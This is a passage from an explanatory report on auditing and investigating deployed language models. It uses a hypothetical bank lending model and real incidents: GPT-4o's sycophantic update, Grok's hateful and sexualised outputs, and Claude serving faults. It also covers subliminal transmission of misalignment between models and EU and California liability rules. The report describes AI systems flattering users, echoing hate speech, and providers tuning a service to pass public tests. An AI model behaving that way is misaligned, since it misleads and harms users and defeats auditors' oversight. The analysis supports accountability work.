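Abraham and Bucknall describe their numerical thresholds as illustrations. They leave open which behaviours should count and how much change is too much. They also expect providers to resist the cost, and warn that a provider could tune its system to stay steady on the reference tests while its behaviour changes elsewhere. They propose legal protection for auditors and researchers who benchmark in good faith, so that outsiders can run such tests. This protection might depend on their publishing their methods, having no commercial purpose and notifying the provider.

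Ristea and Mavroudis suggest combining public and private questions. Anyone can repeat a check with the public questions, and the tester periodically replaces the private ones. If answers to the public questions stay the same but answers to the private ones change, the provider may have tuned the service to the public set.

### Minor patches and evidence of equivalence

An operator might reasonably object that requiring exact identity would void every audit at the next minor patch. OpenAI's system_fingerprint label, for example, changes so often that an audit tied to it could lapse between requests. Operators might also delay security fixes to keep a certificate valid.

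An audit can still apply to a deployed system that isn't identical to the one tested, but that doesn't mean it should carry over by default. Matching every component is the simplest way to show that a result still applies. If something has changed, the operator can try to show that the change doesn't affect the property the auditor tested.

One way to keep an evaluation applicable to a deployed system is to fix the tested parts and let the rest change. *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection* (2025) describes a platform for guardrails, the filters that detect attacks on language models. Each released detector is immutable, and several versions can run side by side. Engineers can therefore put urgent fixes into production without waiting for the lengthy tests that a new detector needs. An audit could cover a fixed set of weights, prompts and filters and allow changes to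 other parts, such as the billing software. The fixed set would also have to include the router, because a change to it could send customers to a different detector even if the detectors themselves stayed the same.

When an update does touch the tested parts, the operator can measure its effect. *RADE* (2026), a framework for routing and escalation in language-model systems, gives a simple statistic for comparing successive versions:

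$$D_{t,t+1} = \Pr_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\,[\,g_t(x) \ne g_{t+1}(x)\,].$$

Here $g_t(x)$ is the type of outcome that version *t* gives for request *x*, such as answering, declining or passing the request to a person. *D* is the share of requests whose outcome changes. *RADE* recommends testing each update on a permanent set of requests and on a fresh set that reflects how requests have shifted.

Suppose the bank runs 2,000 old applications through B and B8, and 30 get a different recommendation. Then *D* is 1.5%. If 15 of them changed from approval to refusal and 15 from refusal to approval, the overall approval rate would stay the same, and a bank that watched only that rate would miss the changes. A value above zero isn't necessarily a failure, since some of the new recommendations may be better, but the comparison identifies the 30 applications that a person should examine.

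If B and B8 both turn someone down but B8 gives a discriminatory reason, *D* doesn't reflect the difference because the outcome type is the same. Random variation can also make B's outcomes differ between runs, so the bank should run B twice to see how large *D* is without an update.

Comparing each version only with the one before it can hide a gradual change. If the bank makes twelve updates and each changes 1% of outcomes, the last version could differ from the audited one on up to 12% of applications. The bank should therefore also compare each new version with the audited version, B, and keep B in working order for as long as it relies on the audit.

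A low *D* also doesn't show that the audited property survived. The most direct evidence would come from repeating the auditor's changed-name test on B8. If B8 gives the same recommendation for both versions of 100 applications, the true rate of name-dependent changes could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. With 3,000 applications and no changes, the upper limit falls to about 0.1%. The bank and the auditor should agree on an acceptable limit before the test, because a small enough test will nearly always find no difference.

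A successful test on B8 would cover only that property and that update. It wouldn't show that B8 resists jailbreaks as well as B does, or that the next version will behave acceptably. *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, another ICML 2026 paper, uses a proof and experiments to show that tests of a model's visible answers can't reliably determine whether it will stay aligned after a later update. The bank therefore can't rely on a single test of B to cover the models it later makes from B.

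The evidence needed depends on what changed and who has to be convinced. For a new version of the inference engine, unchanged hashes for the weights, prompts and filters plus a short regression test seem sufficient for most purposes. New weights or filters call for repeating the audit's tests of the properties they could affect. A regulator who suspects the operator of tuning its service to the tests would also need private test questions and attestation that the retested system is the one in use.

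All these comparisons need a fixed version to start from, and future systems may not have one. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* considers models that keep learning while they serve users. Today, a developer normally freezes the weights, evaluates them and then deploys them. If loan-1 learned from every application, the weights an auditor tested on Monday morning might no longer exist by the afternoon. The bank could save checkpoints regularly and test each one before deploying it, but it would have to hold back what the model had learned until the tests were finished.

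## How does an incident investigation establish what changed?

When a service starts giving bad answers, an investigator has to work back from those answers to establish which system produced them, what had changed, and whether the change was responsible. An auditor works in the other direction, starting with a known system and measuring how it behaves.

### The steps in order

Suppose branch staff report on Friday evening that loan-1 has turned down far more self-employed applicants than usual. The bank changed two things that week. On Tuesday it added a line about irregular income to the system prompt, and on Friday morning the engineer replaced B with B8. Investigators could proceed as follows:

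1. Fix the time and the requests affected. They find out when the bad answers began and ended, and whether they came from particular branches or concerned particular kinds of applicant. They also count the normal answers from the same period, because a few odd refusals may be chance.
2. Recover the served system. For both bad and normal answers, they look up the weights, prompt, settings, filters and software in use.
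3. List every component that changed since the service last worked properly, including changes that everyone thought were harmless.
4. Test each change. In a replay, they run saved requests through the old and new versions of a component. In a rollback, they return the old version to service and see whether the bad answers stop.
5. Ask whether training was the cause, if the tests point to the weights.

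Investigators check training last because it is the slowest to test. An engineer can restore an old prompt in minutes, but finding the part of a training run that caused a behaviour may require retraining the model. If the fault is harming customers, the bank should roll everything back immediately and investigate afterwards, provided it keeps a copy of the failed system.

Many organisations would struggle to establish which system was running when an incident occurred. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a hypothetical bank whose chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. Reviewers need to know which version was live, how the bank had configured it and who had approved it, but this information is often scattered across configuration files, experiment trackers and email threads. In another scenario, patients with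 abnormal test results get follow-up care late, in many cases after doctors used an AI system to draft the visit notes. Reviewers then also need to know how often doctors accepted the drafts almost unedited, since the model may be only part of the cause.

### When two changes act together

Testing changes one at a time can mislead. Suppose the investigators run the same 400 saved applications from self-employed people through all four combinations of weights and prompt, and get these refusal rates:

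| Weights | Old prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|
| B | 20% | 21% |
| B8 | 22% | 35% |

The refusals rose only when both changes were present. An investigator who added each change separately to Monday's system would therefore conclude that neither mattered much, while one who removed each change separately from Friday's system would blame whichever change they had removed. Testing every combination is easy with two changes, but ten changes give 1,024 combinations, so investigators usually have to choose which ones to test.

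### Replaying answers that vary by chance

A single replay proves little when the same system can answer the same question differently. If loan-1 rejected an applicant on Friday and B8 approves the same applicant on Saturday, B8 could still have produced the rejection. Investigators need to replay the request on each version, enough times to detect a rare fault, and compare how often each version gives the disputed answer.

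Replay shows what a system can do and how often, but not what it did on a particular occasion. Suppose the switch to B8 took all of Friday, both versions were answering requests, and the log doesn't show which one handled a certain applicant. If *s* is the share of requests that went to B8, and $q_8$ and $q_B$ are the rates at which B8 and B refuse this applicant in replays, then

$$P(\text{B8} \mid \text{refusal}) = \frac{s\,q_8}{s\,q_8 + (1-s)\,q_B}.$$

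If B8 refuses in 30 of 100 replays and B in 3 of 100, and each version handled half the requests, there is a 91% chance that B8 made the decision. If B8 handled only a tenth, the chance falls to 53%. Replay therefore can't fully replace a missing log, even when the two versions behave very differently.

The test system also has to match the live one. A rollback avoids that problem because it happens on the live service, but other things, such as the mix of customers, may change at the same time. The bank could get better evidence by restoring the old version for a random half of requests and comparing the two halves.

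### GPT-4o: new weights under an old name

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a day-by-day account of the GPT-4o update that made ChatGPT too eager to please. OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished on Friday. By Sunday it had decided the behaviour was unacceptable, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began rolling back to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

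In less than a week, the name GPT-4o referred to at least three systems: the old weights, the new weights with the original prompt, and the new weights with the revised prompt. During the release and the rollback, two users could get different versions at the same time. OpenAI had expected the update to be subtle and had not proactively announced it, so users who noticed a difference had no announced date to work from.

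Training was a plausible cause because the weights had changed. The update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. OpenAI also saw cases in which ChatGPT's memory of a user made the flattery worse, so a component outside the weights may have contributed for some users.

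The rollback is good evidence that the update caused the problem, but it can't show which modification caused it because it removed all of them at once. Ristea and Mavroudis summarise the cause as too much weight on short-term user approval. OpenAI's longer account is more tentative and describes no experiment that separates the effects of the modifications.

A fix in one component, such as the Sunday prompt change, doesn't show that the fault began there, because a new instruction can suppress a behaviour that came from the weights.

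### Grok: prompts and the code around them

In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, including one about a baseball player's salary. In a statement quoted in Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt of Grok's reply bot on X, made at about 3:15 AM PST on 14 May. xAI also said that someone had bypassed its review process for prompt changes, in a passage quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025).

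Even this precise time is ambiguous. California was on daylight saving time in May, so 3:15 AM PST, read literally, was 4:15 AM local time. An hour's error could make some replies appear to come before the change when they came after it, or the reverse. Investigators would also have trouble counting the replies, because many were deleted within hours.

Investigators can also blame a dated change for everything odd that happened around the same time. The Decoder (2025) noted that Grok had also cast doubt on the death toll of the Holocaust, and that xAI had not clarified whether the same prompt change was responsible. xAI has since published Grok's system prompts on GitHub, so outsiders can compare them if a similar incident happens again.

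In July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that a code update at about 11 PM Pacific time on 7 July reactivated old instructions for 16 hours. The instructions would therefore have been in use until about 3 PM Pacific (6 PM Eastern) on 8 July, which fits Engadget's report that Grok's replies stopped that evening.

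xAI looked for the cause with ablations, which means removing parts of a system to see what difference each one makes. It traced the behaviour to a few lines of the instructions. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct", and another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. In some threads, that meant echoing hate speech.

xAI also described the cause as "independent of the underlying language model", in a passage quoted by Wccftech. The ablations don't establish this. They suggest that Grok wouldn't have behaved this way without those lines, but a model with different weights might have received the same lines and still refused to praise Hitler. To separate the two, xAI would have had to try the same instructions with other models, as in the bank's table. Elon Musk had also promoted an update to Grok a few days earlier, so the list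 of recent changes should have had at least one more entry.

### Claude in 2025: faults in serving and routing

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains why some users received worse answers from Claude in August and early September 2025. Anthropic found three overlapping faults and attributed them all to its infrastructure. This implies that the weights were the same on every server, and if they were, a hash check of the weights would have passed throughout.

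From 5 August, a routing error sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests, 0.8% at first, to servers set up for a coming version of the service that could accept much longer texts. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread requests across its servers made the error more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. The share peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's Bedrock service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI.

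About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during the period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. This is consistent with the much lower shares of requests affected, because each person sends many. If 1% of requests were misrouted at random, someone who sent 36 would have about a 30% chance of at least one error. In practice the errors were less evenly spread, because a conversation that reached the wrong server tended to stay there. Some users had repeated problems while others had none, so an investigator who checked a few users at random could easily have concluded that nothing was wrong.

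A second fault began on 25 August, when a wrong setting on some servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely. Thai or Chinese characters could appear in an English answer as a result. The fault affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September.

The remaining fault was in the software that picks the next token. Steps that should have agreed on the most likely token ran at different levels of precision, so that token could drop out of consideration. Engineers had worked around this in December 2024. In August they rewrote the code and removed the workaround, which exposed a deeper error in a shortcut for finding the most likely tokens. The postmortem dates this change to 25 August in one passage and 26 August in another, and its timeline fits the 26th better. Investigators checking a list of recent changes would have found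 the trigger, but the flaw predated those changes.

This fault was also very hard to reproduce. The same prompt could succeed once and fail the next time, and the result could depend on whether engineers had turned on debugging tools. Anthropic confirmed the fault in Haiku 3.5. For Opus 3, it relied on user complaints that matched the symptoms. It never reproduced the fault in Sonnet 4 but rolled the change back there too. The rollback was a sensible precaution, but it doesn't show whether the fault ever affected Sonnet 4.

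Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Anthropic's privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read, so they had fewer bad answers to examine. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, the company didn't immediately connect them with that day's routing change because it had no clear way to match reports to recent changes.

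### Claude Code in 2026: the product around the model

The next spring, Claude Code users complained again. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the problems to three changes in the product. On 4 March 2026, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning setting from high to medium. On 26 March, it released code meant to clear Claude's old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour away. Because of a bug, the code cleared the reasoning again on every later turn, so Claude lost its record of why it had made earlier choices. On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt to write less.

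| Period in 2026 | Changes in effect |
|---|---|
| 4–25 March | Less reasoning by default |
| 26 March–6 April | Less reasoning by default, and the clearing bug |
| 7–9 April | The clearing bug |
| 10–15 April | None of the three |
| 16–19 April | The instruction to write less |

A complaint from 12 April would therefore need a different explanation, unless the user still had an older version of Claude Code without the fix. The possible causes also depend on the model, since the first two changes affected Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, and the new instruction also affected Opus 4.7. Because each change reached different users at different times, the overall effect looked like a general decline in the models.

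Customers who called the same models directly through the API did not have these problems, which suggested that the cause was in the product rather than the weights.

Anthropic's staff couldn't reproduce the clearing bug at first, partly because an internal experiment meant they weren't testing quite the same system as their customers. A separate change to how Claude Code displayed reasoning also hid the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version. Finding and confirming the cause took more than a week.

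The instruction to write less had passed several weeks of tests. During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one by one and used a wider set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic says that the instruction hurt performance in combination with other prompt changes. It doesn't say what share of requests or users any of the three changes affected.

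Some customers were not convinced, including one quoted in Fortune (2026) who welcomed the explanation but did not trust it to be complete. In all of these incidents, the company investigated itself and decided what to publish. Outsiders can check whether the published dates match the timing of the complaints, but they can't repeat a rollback on the company's servers.

### Can anyone say which version of Grok was involved?

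In late December 2025, users of X used Grok to produce large numbers of sexualised images of women and children. Ristea and Mavroudis write that it remains unclear which model version produced the images and which version xAI later deployed to fix the problem. They make this claim in one sentence and describe no investigation of their own, so it needs checking against other evidence.

The public record contains a dated change to the product. Musk promoted a new image-editing feature on 25 December, according to PetaPixel's *X Users Have the Power to Edit Any Image Without Permission* (2025). *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) reports many complaints after the "edit image" button appeared. But the button may not be the whole explanation. Digital Camera World recalls a report from May 2025 that Grok was already undressing people in photos on request.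 Grok started to refuse after that report. The new button may have bypassed whatever produced those refusals, or xAI may have changed the model or its filters in the meantime.

*How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) points out that "Grok" refers both to a family of models and to a chatbot, and that people can reach the models through several other interfaces. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* identifies the image generator as Aurora, a separate xAI model that works with Grok. A version number for the chatbot's language model might therefore not have identified the weights used to generate the images.

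The fixes are easier to trace. On 9 January 2026, xAI limited image generation on X to paying users but left it open in the separate Grok app (Bloomberg Government, *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content*, 2026). On 14 January, X announced restrictions to stop Grok undressing real people (Kapoor, *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*, 2026). xAI could have made both changes without replacing any weights, so a "fixed version" of the model may not exist.

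Ristea and Mavroudis are therefore right that the public can't tie the images to a particular set of weights, but xAI may have the records to do so. The UK regulator Ofcom has used its formal powers to gather extensive information since opening a case on 12 January. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) refers only to "a Grok model on X", and its update of 14 October lists the case as open, with no decision on whether X broke the law.

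Ofcom may not need to know the model version for every part of its case. Among other things, it is investigating whether X updated its risk assessment before making significant changes to the service, according to SCL's *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery* (2026). For that question, the launch date of the editing button may matter more than the name of a checkpoint.

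### Which other models have the same defect?

Once investigators know which system failed, they need to find out what else is at risk. If the serving software caused the failure, they should check other models on the same servers, whatever their ancestry. For example, Anthropic's token-selection fault affected Haiku 3.5 and possibly two other models because they used the same code.

If the cause was in the weights, investigators need the lineage record. Suppose replays had shown that B itself turned down self-employed applicants unfairly under every prompt. The bank should then test A. If A has the same tendency, every model derived from A may have it too, including those at other companies. If A doesn't, the loan files are a more likely source, and the bank should check every other model it trained on them. Shared ancestry is only a reason to test a model, because later training may have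 removed the defect.

A defect can also pass from one model to another through training data that looks harmless. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) showed this with a model they had instructed to love owls. This teacher model wrote sequences of numbers, and the researchers removed any answers that contained anything else. They then fine-tuned a second copy of the original model, the student, on the numbers. Asked for its favourite animal, the student chose owls more than 60% of the time, compared with about 12% before training. Numbers from a teacher without the instruction had no such effect.

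In another experiment, the teacher was a model that had become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on insecure code. The researchers filtered out numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, but the student still gave misaligned answers to about 10% of a set of open-ended questions, compared with less than 1% for students trained on numbers from ordinary models.

The effect mostly disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models. A simplified calculation shows why a shared base matters. Suppose both start from the same weights, and training moves the teacher's weights by a small amount $\delta_T$. If the matrix *J* describes how the outputs respond to small changes in the weights, the teacher's outputs shift by about $J\delta_T$. A student that takes one small training step to imitate those outputs moves its own weights by

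$$\delta_S = \eta\, J^{\top} J\, \delta_T,$$

where η is the size of the step. The overlap between the two movements is

$$\delta_T \cdot \delta_S = \eta\, \lVert J\delta_T \rVert^2 \ge 0,$$

so the student can't move away from the teacher, whatever the training examples are about. A student with different starting weights has a different *J*, and the guarantee no longer holds. The argument covers only one small step, so it doesn't predict how strong the effect will be after a full training run.

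Investigators need development records because outsiders cannot tell from two models' names whether they share an origin. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 could pass animal preferences to each other despite their different names. Cloud and colleagues report that, according to an OpenAI developer, the two models had started from the same initial weights.

Later work reproduced the effect but found it fragile. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues, 2025) traced it mainly to a small number of tokens where teacher models with different preferences would have produced different tokens. Excluding those tokens from training mostly removed the effect, and rewording the prompts was usually enough to suppress it. These experiments show that a defect can spread this way, but they don't measure how often this happens in commercial training.

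If the bank had used B to write training examples for a customer-service model, that model could have picked up B's defect even if none of the examples mentioned loans. Searching the examples for unfair decisions would not rule this out. The bank would need a record of which model wrote the examples and which base model the bank trained on them. It should first test any models that share B's base.

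## Who answers for a deployed model?

Finding the cause of a failure doesn't settle who has to answer for it. Several organisations may have contributed to the system, and each knows things that the others can't easily find out.

### Four parties and what each one knows

Suppose the bank had divided the work on loan-1. One company trained A, a contractor fine-tuned it into B, a host quantized B and served the result as B8, and the bank wrote the system prompt and sent decisions to applicants.

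| Party | Facts it controls | What it usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Original developer | A's training data, code and test results | Who uses A's derivatives, and for what |
| Modifier | The revision of A it started from, the loan files, its own training steps | What went into A, and what the host does to B |
| Host | The weights in memory, their precision, the routing and the request logs | How anyone made B |
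| Organisation using the model | The purpose, the system prompt, and what staff did with the answers | The training, and often the precision and routing |

One company can fill several of these roles, as the bank did when its own engineer made B8.

A model's ancestry isn't enough to determine who is at fault. Suppose investigators trace unfair refusals to A's training data. If A's developer had documented the problem and warned customers not to use A for credit decisions, most people would blame the bank for ignoring the warning. If the developer had known about the problem and hidden it, they would blame the developer. The weights, ancestry and refusals are the same in both cases, but the cases differ in who knew about the defect, who told whom, and who could have prevented the harm.

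Running a model doesn't reveal who introduced a defect. The host's log could show that B8 refused an applicant on Friday, but not whether the tendency behind the refusal came from A, the loan files or the contractor's training. The host may still be at fault for something else, such as quantizing B without telling the bank.

### When is a later version the same model?

The EU's AI Act places most of its duties on the "provider", the organisation that develops a model or system, or has someone develop it, and offers it under its own name. The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as A, and for AI systems built for a particular use, such as loan-1.

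The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) define a model's identity very broadly. The model's lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run that builds its general abilities, and anything the provider later does to the model, before or after release, "forms part of the same model's lifecycle rather than giving rise to new models". The Commission chose this approach because distillation, quantization and merging make it hard to say where one model ends and another begins.

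Under this reading, the GPT-4o that flattered its users and the version OpenAI restored were presumably one model, because OpenAI had only trained it further. The provider therefore has to document a line of checkpoints and keep that documentation up to date. A regulator who wants to know which checkpoint was running on a given day will need other records.

The answer also depends on who makes the change. If A's developer quantizes A, the result is the same model, but if another company does it, the Commission applies a different test.

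### When a modifier becomes a provider

A company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes the provider of the new version only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (roughly, its potential to cause large-scale harm). As an indicator, the Commission uses the amount of computation:

$$C_{\text{modification}} > \tfrac{1}{3}\, C_{\text{original}}.$$

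Suppose the developer trained A with 6 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and the bank fine-tuned it with 10²⁰. The threshold is 2 × 10²⁴, which is 20,000 times what the bank used, so A's developer remains the provider.

If a modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure, the Commission instead sets the threshold at a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models. This can make the test much stricter. A company could use up to 2 × 10²⁴ operations if it knew A's figure, but only about 3.3 × 10²² if it didn't. A developer that keeps its training computation secret could therefore leave its customers with duties they would otherwise avoid.

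Computation is also a poor measure of some dangerous changes. A short fine-tuning run can remove a model's refusals using a tiny fraction of the original computation. The guidelines could still cover such a change, because the threshold is only "indicative" and the principle behind it includes changes in risk. The European Commission's *General FAQ* seems firmer. It says that modifiers become providers "specifically" when they exceed the one-third threshold. Neither document is binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

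A company that becomes a provider by modifying another company's model has to document only the modification, including any new training data. Anyone who wants the model's full history then needs documents from both companies.

A company can also become the provider without changing the weights. If A's developer had clearly excluded use in the EU and the bank built A into a product there anyway, the European Commission would treat the bank as A's provider. The bank would then have to document A's training, even though it took no part in it.

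The guidelines cover hosts in less detail. A website that only stores a model for download is not its provider, but their examples don't include a company that runs someone else's open weights and sells access to them.

### Duties that follow the served system

Loan-1 would also fall under the Act's rules for high-risk systems, because Annex III lists systems that assess people's creditworthiness. The bank would be its provider if it put loan-1 into service under its own name, even though another company remained the provider of A. The bank would also be the "deployer", the Act's term for an organisation that uses a system.

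Article 11 of the EU AI Act requires the provider to write technical documentation before the system goes into service. Annex IV requires this documentation to cover the system's version and its relation to earlier versions, the development steps, and any use of models trained by others. This is the closest the Act comes to requiring one document that covers both lineage and the served system, but the document describes a version of the system, not how a particular request was handled.

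Article 12 requires the system to record events automatically, so that people can trace how it has worked. It doesn't require a lender to record a hash of the weights for each answer. Providers and deployers have to keep these logs for at least six months, though financial law may require banks to keep them longer. Article 18 requires providers to keep the technical documentation for ten years. An applicant who complained after a year could therefore find that the record of their own decision had been deleted, even though the history of loan-1 was still available.

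The EU AI Act defines a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system as a change that the provider didn't plan for in the original conformity assessment (the check that a system meets the Act's requirements) and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. The definition doesn't mention computation. Under Article 25, anyone other than the original provider who makes such a modification becomes the system's new provider.

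Abraham and Bucknall describe the one-third threshold as a test of substantial modification under Article 25, but the guidelines apply it to general-purpose models, whereas Article 25 deals with high-risk systems. The two tests can give opposite results. Suppose the bank sold loan-1 to a smaller lender, which added a prompt telling it to treat applicants under 25 as high risk. The lender would use no training computation, so it wouldn't become a provider of the model. But it could well become the provider of the system, because the new prompt might make loan-1 discriminate.

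Article 73 requires the provider of a high-risk system to report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days of learning about them. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for the most widespread cases. Serious incidents include breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, so discriminatory refusals could qualify. While investigating, the provider must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later assessment of the causes. The bank may therefore have to inform the authorities before it rolls B8 back.

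The Omnibus, a package of amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026, has postponed these duties, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, including credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

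Who pays compensation is a separate question. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Under the directive, a court can order a company to disclose evidence and, if the company doesn't comply, presume that the product was defective. This gives companies a reason to keep deployment logs. However, the directive covers harm such as injury and property damage, so a claim over a refused loan would have to rest on other law.

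### California's rule on modified models

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to developers of "frontier models", which are general models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The count includes later fine-tuning by the developer. The developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of one. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk.

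The law doesn't define "substantially modified". It requires the largest developers to explain in a published safety framework how they decide when a modification is big enough to need a new report. Outsiders can therefore check whether a developer followed its own rule, but the developer sets the threshold.

SB 53 also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. The definition covers dangers such as catastrophic harm and loss of control over a model, so it wouldn't include loan-1's refusals. A host that quantized someone else's frontier model wouldn't ordinarily have to publish a transparency report, because that duty belongs to the company that trained the model.

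| Duty | Who has it | What it attaches to |
|---|---|---|
| EU documentation of a general-purpose model | The model's provider | A lineage, starting with the pre-training run |
| EU risk assessment and incident reports for models with systemic risk | The model's provider | A lineage |
| EU documentation of a high-risk system | The system's provider | A version of the served system, including how its developers made it |
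| EU logging | The system's provider and deployer | The served system in operation |
| EU rule on substantial modification | Whoever makes the change | The served system |
| EU incident reports for high-risk systems | The system's provider | The served system |
| California transparency report | The frontier developer | A released version, mainly its weights |
| California incident report | The frontier developer | A frontier model and the event involving it |

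None of these duties requires anyone to tie an individual answer to an exact set of weights. Abraham and Bucknall argue that current duties apply mainly to the weights, while many changes happen in the surrounding system. That is a fair criticism of the rules for general-purpose models. The high-risk rules cover prompts and filters, but only for certain uses, and they don't apply yet.

### Composer 2 and its undisclosed base model

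In March 2026, Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, launched its Composer 2 model. According to VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model*, the announcement didn't mention that Cursor had built the model from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Within hours, a developer called Fynn had intercepted the tool's traffic and found a model identifier containing "kimi-k2p5-rl". Fynn alleged that Composer 2 was "just Kimi K2.5 with RL" (reinforcement learning).

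The identifier was weak evidence on its own, as is any name that an operator assigns, but it was more persuasive than a public name because Cursor apparently hadn't meant customers to see it. Both companies then confirmed the link. Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice-president, acknowledged the base model the same day, and co-founder Aman Sanger said leaving it out had been a mistake. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), Moonshot said it was proud that Kimi K2.5 had provided "the foundation". Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) also names the base model and says Cursor chose it after testing candidates on coding knowledge and other measures.

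The word "just" was harder to defend. The report describes a long stage of further pre-training, mostly on code, before the reinforcement learning. Cursor also trained some new layers from scratch to make the model run faster. Robinson said that only about a quarter of the computation behind the final model came from the base. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026) also reported this figure, but both press accounts rely on Robinson for it.

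If the figure is right, Cursor used three times as much computation as Moonshot, or nine times the European Commission's threshold. The Commission set the threshold in July 2025 and expected few modifications to reach it at first. Cursor would probably count as the provider of Composer 2 in the EU, though that could change if Robinson didn't count computation the way the Commission does. Cursor could also argue that a model specialised in coding isn't general-purpose, although Composer 2 can search the web, write plans and answer questions as well.

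Cozypet's *What Cursor Didn't Say About Composer 2* quotes a passage from Kimi K2.5's licence that requires some commercial products to "prominently display" the model's name. Cursor's interface didn't do so at launch. In its statement, Moonshot said that Cursor used the model through Fireworks AI, a hosting company, under an authorised commercial partnership. That answers any suggestion that Cursor had taken the model without permission, but Moonshot didn't say there whether the partnership removed the duty to display the name.

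Cursor had withheld part of Composer 2's development history, and it largely repaired the omission by naming the base model. Nobody alleged that customers were getting a different model. The record is still incomplete, however. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that the next version, Composer 2.5, also starts from Kimi K2.5, and lists Composer 2.5's additional training among the undisclosed details.

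### Reflection 70B and its disputed endpoint

The argument over Reflection 70B concerned the opposite problem. In September 2024, Matt Shumer, head of the software company HyperWrite, announced it as the world's best open-source model. He said from the start that it was a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B trained to notice and correct its own mistakes. Glaive AI, a small company, had supplied the training data.

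People who downloaded the weights couldn't reproduce the advertised scores. Shumer blamed faults in the upload and gave some testers access to a hosted version. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, got better results from the hosted version than from the published weights, but pointed out that it couldn't verify what it was testing.

Other users then alleged that the endpoint was passing their requests to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They reported that its answers skipped the word "Claude" and that it seemed to split text into tokens differently from a Llama model. Glaive's founder, Sahil Chaudhary, who had been running the endpoint, denied ever serving another provider's model there and promised evidence. He also admitted that he hadn't been able to reproduce the scores he had given Shumer. Shumer apologised and said he had got ahead of himself.

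In October 2024, Chaudhary published a post-mortem along with model weights, training data and evaluation code. He reported that a bug in the original evaluation code had inflated some results. The score on MATH, a set of competition problems, fell from 79.7% to 70.8%, while the MMLU benchmark score stayed at about 90%.

Failed reproductions showed that the first published weights didn't perform as advertised, and the October release let outsiders test the later claims about the model. But neither could establish what the endpoint had been running in September. The odd answers were suspicious, though training data or a filter could also have produced them. The difference in tokens would be harder to explain away if the measurements were sound. Even with Chaudhary's release, the public evidence neither proves nor disproves the allegation.

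A complete training record for Reflection 70B wouldn't have helped, because the complaint was that a different model was answering. Server logs from that week might have settled the dispute if an independent person had copied them before it began. For Composer 2, the training record was the useful document.

### What developers have reason to withhold

Developers have legitimate reasons for keeping some of this information private. An attacker who knows the exact wording of a safety filter can look for phrases that get past it, and one who knows how requests are routed can target the weakest model. Details of training data and methods may have cost a lot to develop. If users can see when a safeguard activates, they can adjust a request until it no longer does. Anthropic accepted that risk when it replaced Claude Fable 5's hidden safeguard with a visible switch to another model.

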